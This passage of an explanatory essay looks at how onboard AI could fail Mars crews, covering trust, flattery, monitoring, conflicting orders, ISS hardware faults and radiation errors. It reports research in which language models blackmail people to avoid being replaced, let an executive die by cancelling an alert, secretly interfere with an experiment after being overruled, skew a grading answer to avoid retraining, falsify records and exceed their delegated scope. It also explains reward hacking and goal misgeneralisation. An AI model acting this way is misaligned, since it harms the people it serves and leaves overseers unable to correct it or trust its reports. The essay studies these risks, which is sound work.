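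Suppose an AI has to diagnose six unfamiliar faults during a mission. If it has an 80% chance of diagnosing each one correctly, it has a 26% chance of getting all six right. For an AI with a 95% chance on each fault, that rises to 74%. After six correct diagnoses, the crew would therefore have little evidence of which kind of AI they have. They may also count a wrong diagnosis as a success if, for example, restarting a pump clears the alarm anyway.

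Near Mars, a crew could wait for a second opinion from Earth only on problems that developed slowly, but engineers on Earth could still review every AI diagnosis afterwards and tell the crew which ones were wrong. With little extra effort, this would help the crew learn when to trust the AI, provided that the engineers didn't use the same AI to check its diagnoses.

Asking a crew how much they trust the AI does not by itself show whether that trust is calibrated. Josan (2024), in *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation*, gave a standard trust questionnaire to people using Daphne-AT. The average score was about 31 among 12 people in the laboratory, while 16 people in the HERA habitat averaged 26 when they worked alone and 31 when they worked in groups. The uncertainty in each average was about 3 points, so the differences may be due to chance. Even a large difference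 would be hard to interpret, because high trust is a good sign only if the assistant is reliable.

### Company, flattery and mood

Crew members could talk to an onboard AI about personal matters, such as a marriage, as well as about equipment. In a group of four, a person may have nobody to complain to about the other three, and a reply from a friend on Earth may take 40 minutes. A conversational AI would be available at any hour and would not be hurt by what it heard. It could help someone rehearse an awkward conversation with a crewmate, or provide some variety.

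*Integrating Human-In-The-Loop AI to Tackle Space Communication Delay Challenges* (Mavrakis, Law and Shum, 2025), a position paper rather than a trial with a crew, considers using deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people, to support emotional contact with loved ones despite the delay. A deepfake of her husband might comfort a crew member who badly misses home, but if it made a promise or started an argument that he knew nothing about, she could respond as though he had.

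Emotional dependence on an AI would be a particular problem in a small crew because its members need one another. Someone who takes every worry to the AI may stop talking to the others, who then have less chance to notice that she is struggling. She may also find it harder to switch off a system she regards as a friend, even when its technical advice is poor. If the same computer runs the AI companion and the air supply, one failure could disable both, leaving her without her confidant during an emergency. No study has followed a space crew with an AI companion for long enough to show how likely any of this is.

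Flattery could harm the crew's technical judgement too. Language models can learn to agree with people because people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering.

Suppose a commander has a 60% chance of being right about which valve has failed. An honest AI agrees with her 90% of the time when she is right and 20% of the time when she is wrong. If it agrees, the chance that she is right rises to about 87%. A flattering AI agrees 95% of the time when she is right and 85% of the time when she is wrong, so its agreement raises the chance to only 63%. The commander would hear the same encouraging answer from either AI, and might skip a test she needed to do.

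AI could also monitor the crew's mood and performance. In 2019 GeekWire reported on a NASA research programme for software that would detect when an astronaut's performance had dropped and offer help. The software might take over a task if performance fell below a threshold the astronaut had chosen. At the time, NASA psychiatrists spoke privately with station crews every couple of weeks, which would be harder on the way to Mars.

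Such warnings would be useful. Steve Kozlowski, a psychologist who studies isolated crews, told GeekWire that in every simulated mission longer than six months, one or two people had fallen out of step with the others, usually after four to seven months. Noshir Contractor, a behavioural scientist, found that how crewmates communicated, such as how quickly they answered each other, gave better warning than what they said. Software could therefore check for trouble without reading private messages.

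False alarms would be common if serious problems were rare. Suppose software checks each of four people once a week for three years, and that in ten of those 624 checks the person is in real difficulty. If it catches 90% of those cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will raise about 9 true alarms and 31 false ones. A mistaken private suggestion to rest or call a friend would do little harm, but a mistaken report to the commander could do much more. People who feared being reported might also learn to answer messages promptly and hide how they felt. For these reasons, who may see the results becomes a political question in a settlement.

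### Which skills could a crew safely lose?

In a letter about the Polish colonoscopy study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that losing a skill is not always harmful. When a reliable tool takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and can give more attention to the rest. They call this "skill reallocation" and compare AI with calculators and autopilots. In their view, reallocation becomes unsafe only when an institution fails to preserve the skills people need when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

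A crew can let its skill at arithmetic by hand lapse, because it can carry several calculators that share no parts and check one against another in seconds. If all of them failed, somebody could still do long division slowly from memory or a book. Autopilots are a more worrying comparison. In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers cite evidence that heavy use of automation has weakened pilots' manual flying, though they describe their own study as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions.

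A crew could decide which skills to keep using time to effect, which is how long a fault takes to do harm. They could probably let a skill fade if they could relearn it from a manual in that time. This would be true of planning next month's greenhouse work, but they would need to stay practised at sealing a fast leak. They would also need to know enough to notice the AI's mistakes, because they wouldn't consult a manual unless they knew there was a problem.

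### What practice would cost

Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. In a habitat, a crew member might control one of two carbon dioxide removers manually while the other ran as usual, so that a mistake would not endanger anyone.

Surprise drills are better practice for rare emergencies. Mission control could write them in advance and send them in a sealed file, so the communication delay would not matter. Drills can't simulate faults that nobody has thought of, but Bainbridge noted that trainers can teach general strategies using faults the trainees have never met. She warned against making the computer fail artificially to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. The drills should therefore imitate broken equipment and not secretly corrupt the AI's advice during real work.

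The AI could also ask for the crew's diagnosis before giving its own. This resembles what Sánchez calls calibrated reliance, in which a doctor forms an opinion before consulting the AI and then looks into any disagreement. If the AI settled on its answer before seeing the crew's, that would also help with flattery. Sánchez presents calibrated reliance as a framework, not a tested treatment. It would be the wrong approach during a fire or a fast leak, and it takes effort. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with computer help because they made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer's as well.

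Paper procedures still work when every screen is dark, but they can't cover every fault. The crew must understand the equipment well enough to handle the faults the procedures leave out. Bainbridge thought it odd to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence.

An invented schedule for the four-person base shows roughly what all this might cost.

| Remedy | Schedule | Crew-hours a year |
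|---|---|---|
| Manual operation | 2 hours per person each week | 416 |
| Surprise drills | 3 hours for the whole crew each month | 144 |
| Crew diagnosis before the AI's | 5 minutes for one person on each of 200 faults | 17 |
| Practice with paper procedures | 1 hour per person each month | 48 |

Practising without the AI takes 625 crew-hours in total, or 7.5% of the crew's time if each person works 40 hours a week. If each of the AI's 198 repairs would otherwise have taken three crew-hours, the AI saves 594 hours, slightly less than the practice takes. The AI might still be essential, since it can monitor the equipment all night and respond within seconds. But planners who counted the hours it saved and left out the practice would promise more science than the crew had time to do. Bainbridge expected this trade-off when she wrote that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest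 investment in training.

The crew could save time by getting some of their practice from real work. If they repaired 40 of the routine faults themselves, with the AI checking, each person would handle ten a year, and the repairs would take 120 crew-hours in all. Replacing the weekly manual sessions with these repairs would cut the total to about 330 hours. Routine faults would not prepare anyone for the worst cases, so the crew would still need the drills.

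Nobody knows how much practice is enough. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI, and a crew could do the same by timing its unaided repairs during drills. Mission control could make the drills less frequent if the times stayed short for a year, and the crew would find out about any slowdown before a real emergency.

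## Where could the goals of the AI, the crew and Earth differ?

An onboard AI would have several principals, meaning people or organizations whose instructions it should follow or whose interests it should serve. They could include the commander, the rest of the crew, the agency that sent them, the company that owns the software and, in a settlement, the residents. Crews and mission control have disagreed even without an AI aboard, and an AI that took orders from both would have to deal with their disagreements.

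### The Skylab 4 dispute

On 16 November 1973 three astronauts left for Skylab, America's first space station, on a mission that lasted 84 days. None of them had been to space before. Planners usually gave a new crew a few lighter weeks to get used to weightlessness, but this time they scheduled the work as if the crew had already adapted. They also added medical experiments, 50% more exercise and observations of a comet. The astronauts fell behind, and for several weeks mission control did not act on their requests for a lighter schedule.

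NASA's *The Real Story of the Skylab 4 “Strike” in Space* disputes the popular story that the crew turned off the radio and took a day off in protest. It traces the story to a 1976 magazine article that cited no sources and a 1980 Harvard Business School case study, which dates the strike to 27 December. The transcripts for that day record medical tests, seven and a half hours of solar observations and three television broadcasts. Mission control had scheduled the previous day as a day off. On Christmas Day the station was out of radio range for about 90 minutes, which may explain the detail about the radio. NASA is not neutral here, but it published the transcripts soon after the mission. Edward Gibson, one of the three astronauts, also disputes the story in Jacobin's *Houston, We Have a Labor Dispute* (2021).

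The two sides settled the real dispute by airing their complaints in three ten-minute radio sessions on 30 December. The proposals included protecting days off, keeping the time around sleep clear and giving the crew time to move between jobs. Productivity rose, and the crew completed more science than planned. Flight director Neil Hutchinson later admitted that the ground team had planned the early schedules badly. With a round-trip delay of 40 minutes, neither side could have received a reply within those 30 minutes of radio time.

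Everyone involved wanted a successful mission and disagreed only about the pace. Even an AI that worked correctly could have caused problems if it had managed the timetable. If the planners had set it to complete as many experiments as possible, it could have filled every gap in the day while the crew grew more tired. If it had been set to follow the commander's orders, it might have cut the workload as soon as he asked, and scientists might have lost comet observations that nobody could repeat.

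### Crews that tell Earth less

In 2019 six people spent 120 days in sealed chambers in Moscow on a simulated flight to the Moon called SIRIUS-19. They could phone mission control without delay during the first and last ten days. For most of the time in between, messages took five minutes each way. *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* (Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues, 2021) reports 320 calls in the first ten days and 34 in the last ten, with an average length of about two minutes in both periods. The crew also sent fewer video messages as the weeks passed, and mentioned fewer problems and made fewer requests in them.

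Mars-500, the earlier simulated flight to Mars, showed a similar pattern. The crew told mission control less about their needs and made more decisions on their own, which sometimes left the controllers unable to give practical advice. The researchers call this "detachment".

Some of the fall in contact may reflect competence, because people who have learned to fix a pump don't need to ask for help with it. Crews also ask many questions in the first ten days of a mission that they don't need to ask again. With only one crew of six, we cannot tell how much of the fall came from experience and how much from growing distance. HI-SEAS's *Mission Operational Autonomy* describes a study that could help, in which a crew in a simulated planetary base would move from close supervision to near-full independence over eight months, but it gives no results.

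If a crew stopped confiding in Earth, mission control might ask the AI instead. Suppose an astronaut faints on the treadmill and her crewmates agree not to mention it, but the AI has her heart trace. If it reports the episode, the crew may stop wearing their monitors. If it doesn't, the doctors on Earth lose information they consider essential. The people involved must agree on what the AI may pass on before anyone can program it to handle this conflict.

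### Instructions that contradict each other

An AI could fail the people it serves because their instructions conflict, because its assigned objective leaves out something important, or because it learned the wrong goal in training.

Earth and the crew could give the AI conflicting instructions. For example, Earth might tell the AI before launch never to let the oxygen reserve fall below 30 days' supply. Months later, the commander might order it to fill the tanks of two spacesuits for an urgent job outside, which would leave 28 days' supply. The AI cannot obey both orders. If its designers never decided whose order takes priority, its choice may depend on something as arbitrary as how each order was worded. HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is a famous fictional example of an AI with conflicting instructions.

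Designers can rank the AI's principals in advance and require it to report any conflict it finds. AI companies already publish similar rules for their models, and *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) quotes from two sets. Anthropic's constitution says that Claude should not deceive its principals or secretly withhold effort. It also says that if departing from instructions seems justified, Claude should choose the most cautious option, such as raising concerns or declining to continue. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to pursue extra goals of their own, including enforcing the law or morality.

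These rules work well in an office, where an assistant that refuses to continue usually does little harm. An AI that runs an air supply would need to hand control to a person or to simple automation before it stopped, because something would have to take over immediately.

### A limit that becomes a target

A proxy objective is a measurable target that stands in for what people want. Suppose a crew tells the AI to use as little power as possible while keeping carbon dioxide in the cabin below 1%. The equipment has to remove all the carbon dioxide the crew breathes out, whatever the concentration. Air at 0.9% carries three times as much carbon dioxide as air at 0.3%, so the fans need to move only a third as much air. The AI therefore saves power by holding the cabin at 0.9%.

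The AI has followed its instructions exactly, but some of the crew may have headaches. The crew has also lost most of its safety margin. If the equipment failed, carbon dioxide would reach 1% in about two hours, compared with about 15 hours from a starting level of 0.3%.

If P is the power used and c is the concentration, the AI is minimising P while keeping c below 1%. The crew would have preferred it to minimise something like P + wc, where w is the amount of power they would give up to lower the concentration by one unit. Their instruction left out wc, in effect setting w to zero. They could add the term, but they would still have to agree on w, and they might have forgotten something else, such as fan noise.

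A cleverer AI might guess that the crew wanted fresh air. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) discusses the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between following orders literally and acting on a model of what people intend. Acting on intent avoids many foolish results. But the more freedom a system has to interpret its orders, the harder it is to predict, and a crew will have trouble controlling life support it can't predict.

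In a worse version, the AI would lower the reading by altering the sensor, without changing the air. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. Uuk and colleagues examined two studies in which some language models went from simple cheating to tampering with their own reward, though rarely and in artificial conditions.

### The wrong lesson from training

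Developers can also reward the right outcome and get an AI that has learned a different goal. Suppose they train a habitat AI on 10,000 simulated emergencies and reward it whenever everyone survives. The danger is always outside, such as a radiation storm or a torn spacesuit, so the AI earns its reward by keeping people indoors. It would get a perfect score whether it had learned to protect people or only to keep them indoors.

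Then a fire starts inside the habitat. The crew run for the rover docked at the airlock, and the AI keeps the hatch shut.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Another 10,000 emergencies of the same kind would not reveal it, but a single indoor fire might. It is hard to think of the indoor fire beforehand, along with every other situation in which the two goals call for different actions. A hatch with a mechanical handle would protect the crew even if nobody had thought of the fire.

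Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for goal misgeneralisation as "weakly plausible". They use this rating when findings suggest a danger but come from tests with serious limitations, so it does not mean that the danger is unlikely. Few studies have looked for goal misgeneralisation, and most of the evidence comes from narrow experiments.

### A repair that could kill one person

Even an AI that wanted exactly what the people it served wanted would need them to tell it what that was. For example, a crew of six with a damaged cooling line might have to choose between two risks. One of them could go outside and repair it now, with a 3% chance of being killed, or they could wait for advice from Earth, with a 1% chance that the line bursts first and kills all six.

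| | Repair now | Wait for Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Chance that anyone dies | 3% | 1% |
| Risk to the person who would go outside | 3% | 1% |
| Risk to each of the other five | 0% | 1% |

An AI that minimises expected deaths will recommend the repair, but one that minimises the chance of any death will recommend waiting. They agree on every fact, so more data about the cooling line would not settle the question. The commander might favour the repair because it protects most of the crew, while an agency might prefer to wait if it fears that a single death could end the programme.

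The choice also depends on the size of the crew and the risk estimates. Waiting carries 0.01 expected deaths per person, so with two people aboard both rules would favour waiting, and with three the expected deaths from waiting and repairing would be equal. If the true risk of the repair were 6% or more, the repair would lose its advantage even for six people. The AI would probably supply these estimates, so it could strongly influence the decision without having authority to make it.

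Suppose the engineer, the only person trained for the job, volunteers. The numbers stay the same, but her consent largely removes the strongest objection to the repair, which was that the other five would be trading her life for their own safety. The commander could still refuse to send her.

If she declines, expected deaths are still two to one in favour of the repair, so an AI that counted only deaths would give the same advice as before. It might even look for the most persuasive way to make the case to her. An AI that treated consent as a condition would drop the repair from its options unless somebody else could do it.

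Consent can't be a simple veto, though, because waiting also puts five people at a risk they may not have accepted. Many people think sending someone into danger is worse than leaving an existing danger alone, but others reject the distinction when inaction is expected to kill more people. Astronauts may also have agreed before launch to obey such orders, but a child born in a settlement would have made no such agreement.

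If all six could do the repair, they could draw lots. Before the draw, each person would face a one-in-six chance of a 3% risk, or 0.5%, which is half the risk of waiting. All six could therefore agree to the draw out of self-interest alone. The person who lost would then face the full 3% risk and might want to back out. A crew would do well to decide before launch whether to allow that.

### The blackmail experiments

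In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments that put language models in conflict with the people they worked for. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) summarises the design. A model could read an invented company's emails and find out that another AI with different goals was about to replace it, or that the company was changing its strategy. In the best-known version, the emails also showed that an engineer was having an affair.

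Many models threatened to expose the affair unless the company left them running. Fortune (2025) reports blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme test, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. This version most resembles a space habitat, where an AI might control the alarms.

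Anthropic's later explanation resembles the airlock example. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that the company's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training a model on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour.

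Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. That is a large improvement, but Anthropic had trained both Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on situations much like the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but it still misbehaved in less familiar situations more often than some later models. When researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose to about 7%, according to Lynch and colleagues. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks cannot yet rule out catastrophic actions by a model acting on its own.

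Other researchers question what such experiments measure. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares the wider study of AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes, which relied too much on striking anecdotes and often lacked controls. It does not claim that scheming is impossible. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may seem to protect itself because its instructions were ambiguous, it was playing a role, training had rewarded it for finishing tasks, or it really had the goal of protecting itself. Follow-up work on a separate shutdown experiment traced much of the apparent self-preservation to unclear instructions and the incentive to finish the task.

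An AI that cut off a crew's oxygen while role-playing a villain would do the same harm as one that intended to hurt them. The crew would need to know the cause to prevent it from happening again, because clearer instructions might correct a misunderstanding but would do little to change a settled goal.

### What tests of 2026 models found

In summer 2026 Lynch and colleagues tested newer models in other invented dilemmas. In one, the model worked at an AI laboratory, where its manager had overruled its objection to an experiment on another model. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models never hid interference in a combined 200 runs, but all of them sometimes interfered openly, from 2 of 20 runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 13 of 20 for Claude Opus 4.6.

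Crews can deal with open interference from an AI much more easily than with hidden interference. They can argue with an AI that tells them it has put a repair on hold, but they may not discover that it has falsely reported a repair as finished. In an emergency, though, even an open hold could kill someone.

A second test is relevant to the reports an AI might send to Earth. The researchers asked models to judge whether another model had followed its instructions. The other model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct answer was "no". When told that a "no" would help train away such refusals, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 86% of the time. When told that a "yes" would have that effect instead, it gave the wrong answer 17% of the time. A stricter definition of following instructions reduced the 86% to 7%, largely because the model then declined to answer.

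Mission control might run into the same problem if it asked an onboard AI whether the crew had followed a safety rule and the AI expected its answer to lead to an unfair punishment. It would be safer to ask for the facts, such as when a valve closed, and leave the verdict to people.

These rates do not measure how often an AI would misbehave on a real mission. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and had adjusted their scenarios to particular models, so they warn against ranking the models by the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. With only 20 runs, a model that never misbehaved could still have a true rate as high as about 16%.

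AI agents repeatedly exceeded the scope of their assigned work in 2026, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* and the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

### Does the software have goals at all?

For much of the equipment in a habitat, such as a valve that closes when the pressure drops or a program that looks up repair procedures, talk of goals is only shorthand for what engineers built it to do. An apparent conflict with this equipment is a mistake in the design or a dispute between people. The engineer who wrote the carbon dioxide instruction left something out, and the Skylab planners made the timetable too full. Blaming an AI in cases like these would draw attention away from the people who could fix the problem.

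Studies of everyday AI agents give this view some support. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), 261 of 695 cases involved an agent doing more than the user thought they had delegated. Whether a case counts depends on the user's understanding as well as the agent's conduct, so clearer permissions would probably have prevented some of them. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) attributes 4.2% of the failures it counts to agents that took a serious step without asking, and 1.2% to agents that asked unnecessarily. Users may be quicker to complain about the first, but designers could reduce both by specifying which actions need approval.

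The argument that software has no goals gets weaker as the software becomes more capable. One test is to block the usual route to a result and see whether the system finds another, which a jammed valve would not do. Gemini 3.1 Pro found several ways to undermine an experiment it had objected to, and it makes sense to call that a goal for safety purposes, whether or not the model wanted anything. A crew could not plan for such a system as they would for a jammed valve, even if it was only playing a part, as a sceptic could argue.

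### Whom should the AI obey?

The simplest rule is for the AI to obey the commander. This is fast, works during a communications blackout, and makes it clear who is responsible. But it also makes the AI's conduct only as good as the commander's. In another test by Lynch and colleagues, the founder of an invented company asked models to help him hide a suspicious payment. DeepSeek V4 altered or created misleading records in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 13, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. A commander could use a model that falsifies records to conceal a missed safety check.

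Disobedience can go wrong too. In some runs, GPT-5.5 detected what the founder was doing and warned his investors from his laptop. Lynch and colleagues think it should only have refused to help, because a model that is mistaken about someone's guilt could do serious and permanent harm.

An AI that obeyed mission control would draw on more expertise and on people who are not tired or frightened. But orders from Earth could be most of an hour out of date, and none would arrive during a blackout. Mission control can also be wrong for weeks, as it was about Skylab's schedule. If the AI always sided with Earth, the crew would see it as an informer and tell it less, so it would know less about the people it was supposed to protect.

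A third arrangement sets fixed limits on what the commander and Earth can order. Neither could order the AI to falsify a safety record, lock people out of a shelter or cut off somebody's air. Within those limits, the commander would decide anything that could not wait, and Earth could decide the rest or advise on it. The AI could object to an order openly but not work against it in secret.

Fixed limits also have a weakness, because someone has to write them before anyone knows what will happen. The 30-day oxygen reserve was a fixed limit, and it would have stopped the crew from doing an urgent job. The more limits there are, the more often they will conflict. It would be better to have few of them and to let two crew members lift the less fundamental ones together, with a record that Earth could read. If the commander gave a dangerous order by mistake and the second person had a 70% chance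 of noticing, about 30% of such mistakes would get through. The benefit would be smaller if the second person were afraid to contradict the commander.

For an early outpost, giving a commander authority within a few fixed limits seems the best of these arrangements, provided that the crew help write the limits before they leave. In the case of the cooling line, the AI would show all six crew members both calculations and how uncertain the estimates were. The commander would then decide what to do, but could not send the engineer outside against her will.

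## How would an AI built into a remote settlement fail?

An onboard AI could follow every order correctly and still endanger the crew, because the sensors, computers and software updates it depends on can go wrong even when there is no disagreement about goals. No AI has yet run a crew's life support, so the best evidence about such failures comes from ordinary automation on the International Space Station, radiation tests of AI hardware, and simulations.

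### One damp connector

On 13 June 2007, the six Russian computers that controlled the station's orientation all shut down. They worked in two sets of three so that the station could keep working if one broke. They also ran equipment that supplied oxygen and removed carbon dioxide, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Troubles of an old space station*.

Russian officials first blamed power from a new American solar panel. IEEE Spectrum's *Space Station* (2007) traces the failure to a device meant to protect the computers by switching them off during a power surge. A faulty dehumidifier had let water condense on the device's connector. The pins corroded, and a short circuit sent a false "power off" command to all three processing units at once, so having three units did not prevent the failure.

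The crew got the computers working within days by bypassing the device with jumper cables, although nobody yet understood the fault. The bypass also removed the protection against a real surge. Weeks later, after electronic probes had failed to find the cause, two cosmonauts took the equipment apart and saw the corrosion.

*NASA helps review space station failure* (Route Fifty, 2007) reports that the crew's air and water were in no immediate danger. Gyroscopes in the American section and the thrusters of a visiting space shuttle kept the station steady. According to *NASA Eyes Workarounds for Space Station Computer Glitch*, engineers considered using the rockets of docked Russian spacecraft to keep it steady after the shuttle left. Even so, *Space station computer crash a mystery* (Brumfiel, 2007) called those roughly two days arguably the greatest danger the station had faced.

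Software can't recognise a false signal like this one, or the ammonia alarm of 2015, without something to compare it with. A common safeguard is to install three sensors and use the middle reading, which works if only one breaks. If damp, dust or a manufacturing fault affects all three, the middle reading will be wrong too, so at least one sensor should work on a different principle. The crew would then have to carry another kind of spare part and learn another calibration procedure.

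### How much is a second copy worth?

A common-mode failure is one cause that disables several supposedly independent backups at once. NASA's human-rating standard calls common-mode software failure "the most insidious failure mode". Every copy of a program meets the same unexpected condition, such as a division by zero, and fails at the same time or in quick succession. Redundant computers can outvote one with broken hardware, but voting doesn't help if they all have the same error. The standard warns that the failure could cause harm before the computers finish restarting.

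As a hypothetical example, a base has two controllers for its air supply, each with a 0.01 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Suppose each of two controllers has a 0.01 chance of failing, and a tenth of those failures come from a cause that disables both. The chance of a shared failure is then 0.001, and the chance that both fail separately is 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, roughly eleven times what it would be if the failures were independent. A third identical controller would barely reduce it, because the shared cause would still have a 0.001 chance of disabling all three.

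A tenth is probably optimistic for backups that run the same AI model. A hardware fault may affect only one computer, but two copies of a model given the same readings will often make the same mistake. If half the failures came from the model, the chance of losing both controllers would be about 0.005, or 50 times the independent figure. If all of them did, it would be 0.01, and the backup would be useless. Models from different companies would be less alike, but they could still share mistakes if they were trained on the same maintenance records.

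A cruder backup could be much more useful. Suppose the AI has a 0.01 chance of failing, and the second controller follows a few fixed rules and fails five times as often, but for entirely different reasons. The chance that both fail is then 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, a tenth of the chance for two AI controllers that share half their failures.

In practice, a backup always shares something with the main system, even if only the room they are in. NASA gives the example of dissimilar systems whose power cables all run through one conduit, so a single cut disables them all. The agency prefers dissimilar backups where practical, but recognises that they add mass, use power and make the vehicle more complex, which can reduce safety. If there is enough time, engineers can instead plan to restart or repair the software. In phases of flight that don't allow time for this, managers may have to accept the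 risk. In a habitat, the backup could be a simple controller that only kept the air breathable. It would waste power and might harm the crops, but engineers could test it thoroughly.

### A module that tried to leave

On 29 July 2021, a 20-tonne Russian laboratory module called Nauka docked with the International Space Station. About three hours later, as two cosmonauts were preparing to open the hatch, a two-line warning appeared in mission control in Houston. EarthSky's *The Nauka module mishap that sent ISS tumbling* reports that the flight director, Zebulon Scoville, first wondered if it was a false reading. Then he saw ice and thruster firings on the video screens. Nauka was firing its thrusters to move away from the station while still attached to it.

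Russia's space agency said a brief software failure had caused the Nauka module to carry out a command to fire its engines and withdraw, according to *Russia Blames Software Error For Nauka Misfire* (2021). Sergei Krikalev, head of the agency's crewed programmes, said the control system had operated as if Nauka had not yet docked, The Moscow Times (2021) reports. If he was right, the module's action might have been reasonable for a spacecraft flying alone.

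Mission control in Houston declared a loss of attitude control (the station's orientation) at 12:42 p.m. Eastern time. Nobody could switch Nauka off because engineers had not yet set up the link for sending it commands through the station, and it would not pass over a Russian ground station for about 70 minutes.

The station detected the unwanted motion and automatically fired thrusters on another Russian module, Zvezda, to counter it, according to *Russia's Nauka module briefly tilts space station with unplanned thruster fire* (Bartels, 2021). Nauka's thrusters had more leverage than Zvezda's because of their position, so controllers also used the thrusters of a docked cargo ship.

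Nauka stopped firing after about 15 minutes. Astronomy's *International Space Station saved from out-of-control spin* says that it ran out of propellant, but Scoville said he did not know why it had stopped. The station turned about 540 degrees, not the 45 degrees NASA first reported, and came to rest upside down before turning back. Controllers regained control at 1:29 p.m., after 47 minutes. When the station next flew over Russia, controllers there sent commands to prevent another firing.

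The rotation never exceeded 0.56 degrees a second, too slow for the crew to feel, and NASA said they were never in danger. But Scoville declared a spacecraft emergency for the first time in his career, and Krikalev wanted specialists to check whether the forces had strained the station's structure. The controllers had plenty of help. According to NASA's *Multipurpose Logistics Module (MLM) Emergency*, a flight-dynamics team had been on standby since two days before the docking, and it put more people on the consoles and coordinated the communications network.

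A switch in the docking port could prevent a similar accident by cutting power to a module's thrusters once it had docked, whatever its software calculated. A jammed switch could stop a crew from leaving in an emergency, so they would need a manual way to bypass it. An AI agent's permission to move a vehicle or empty a tank could similarly expire when it had finished the job, although this would cause a short delay whenever it needed the permission again. Before connecting new equipment, the crew should test that they can stop it themselves, because near Mars they could not rely on someone on Earth to send the command.

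### Radiation and silent errors

A charged particle passing through a chip can flip a bit, changing a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Many flips are harmless, but a flip can change a number in a neural network or an instruction in the program that runs it. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), which describes a fault-tolerant AI chip for satellites, gives estimates of how often bits flip. The last column applies these estimates to one gigabyte of memory.

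| Conditions | Flips per bit per day | Flips per gigabyte per day |
|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit | about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 |
| Geostationary orbit, quiet Sun | about 4.66 × 10⁻⁹ | 37 |
| Geostationary orbit, extreme solar event | up to 10⁻² | up to 80 million |

Earth's magnetic field gives less protection in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, so the rates there are a better guide for a ship on its way to Mars than the rate in low orbit. Rates also vary with the type of chip and its shielding. A few metres of soil over a base's computers would greatly reduce them.

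Error-correcting memory can repair most isolated bit flips, but it doesn't protect the whole processor. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports tests of graphics processors that ran neural networks while exposed to a neutron beam. Error correction cut the overall error rate about tenfold. It did not reduce the number of critical errors, those that changed which objects the network detected, because they came from unprotected parts of the chip.

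Neighbouring bits may also flip together more often in newer chips, and simple error-correcting codes cannot repair these clusters. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) therefore proposes using software to repair the network on ordinary hardware, instead of building radiation-resistant chips.

A failure can also be hard to notice. Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, put a small commercial computer in a proton beam while its neural network repeatedly classified ten pictures. In one block of 100 answers, the first 61 were correct and the next 39 were all "bird", although none of the pictures showed a bird. The answers kept arriving every 23 or 24 milliseconds, the error log contained nothing relevant, the power readings were normal, and the computer had passed a memory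 test just before the block.

The sequence ended only because the test schedule reloaded the chip. The next block failed to finish, so the record does not show whether reloading fixed the fault. The beam also interrupted the work seven times. Operators had to restart the program twice, reboot or reset the board four times, and switch the power off and on once.

A watchdog, a device that checks whether a program is still running, could have caught the interruptions but not the 39 wrong answers. The beam was far more intense than natural radiation and the board had no special protection, so the test shows what kinds of failure to expect but very little about how often they would occur in a habitat. Memon and colleagues also kept the answers from only 62 of 92 blocks, so they may have missed other errors.

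They recommend checking the computer's answers directly. If every twentieth picture had been a test with a known answer other than "bird", the checker would have caught the fault within half a second, using about 5% of the computer's time. A habitat could mix recorded readings from known faults into its AI's work in the same way, provided that the AI's responses to these tests never operated a real valve. Half a second would be quick enough for air quality but might be too slow for a landing.

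Google has tested one of its data-centre AI chips, a Trillium TPU, for possible use in low Earth orbit. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) found roughly one silent error for every 17 rads of radiation. They estimate that a well-shielded chip in their planned orbit would receive 150 rads a year, and so have about nine silent errors. At one answer a second, that is about one error in three million answers, which they consider probably acceptable for running a model. That rate would be acceptable for advice about growing tomatoes, which someone can check, but the computer should repeat the calculation on another chip before venting oxygen. Repeating it would double the power needed, so it would make sense only for the few actions that nobody can undo.

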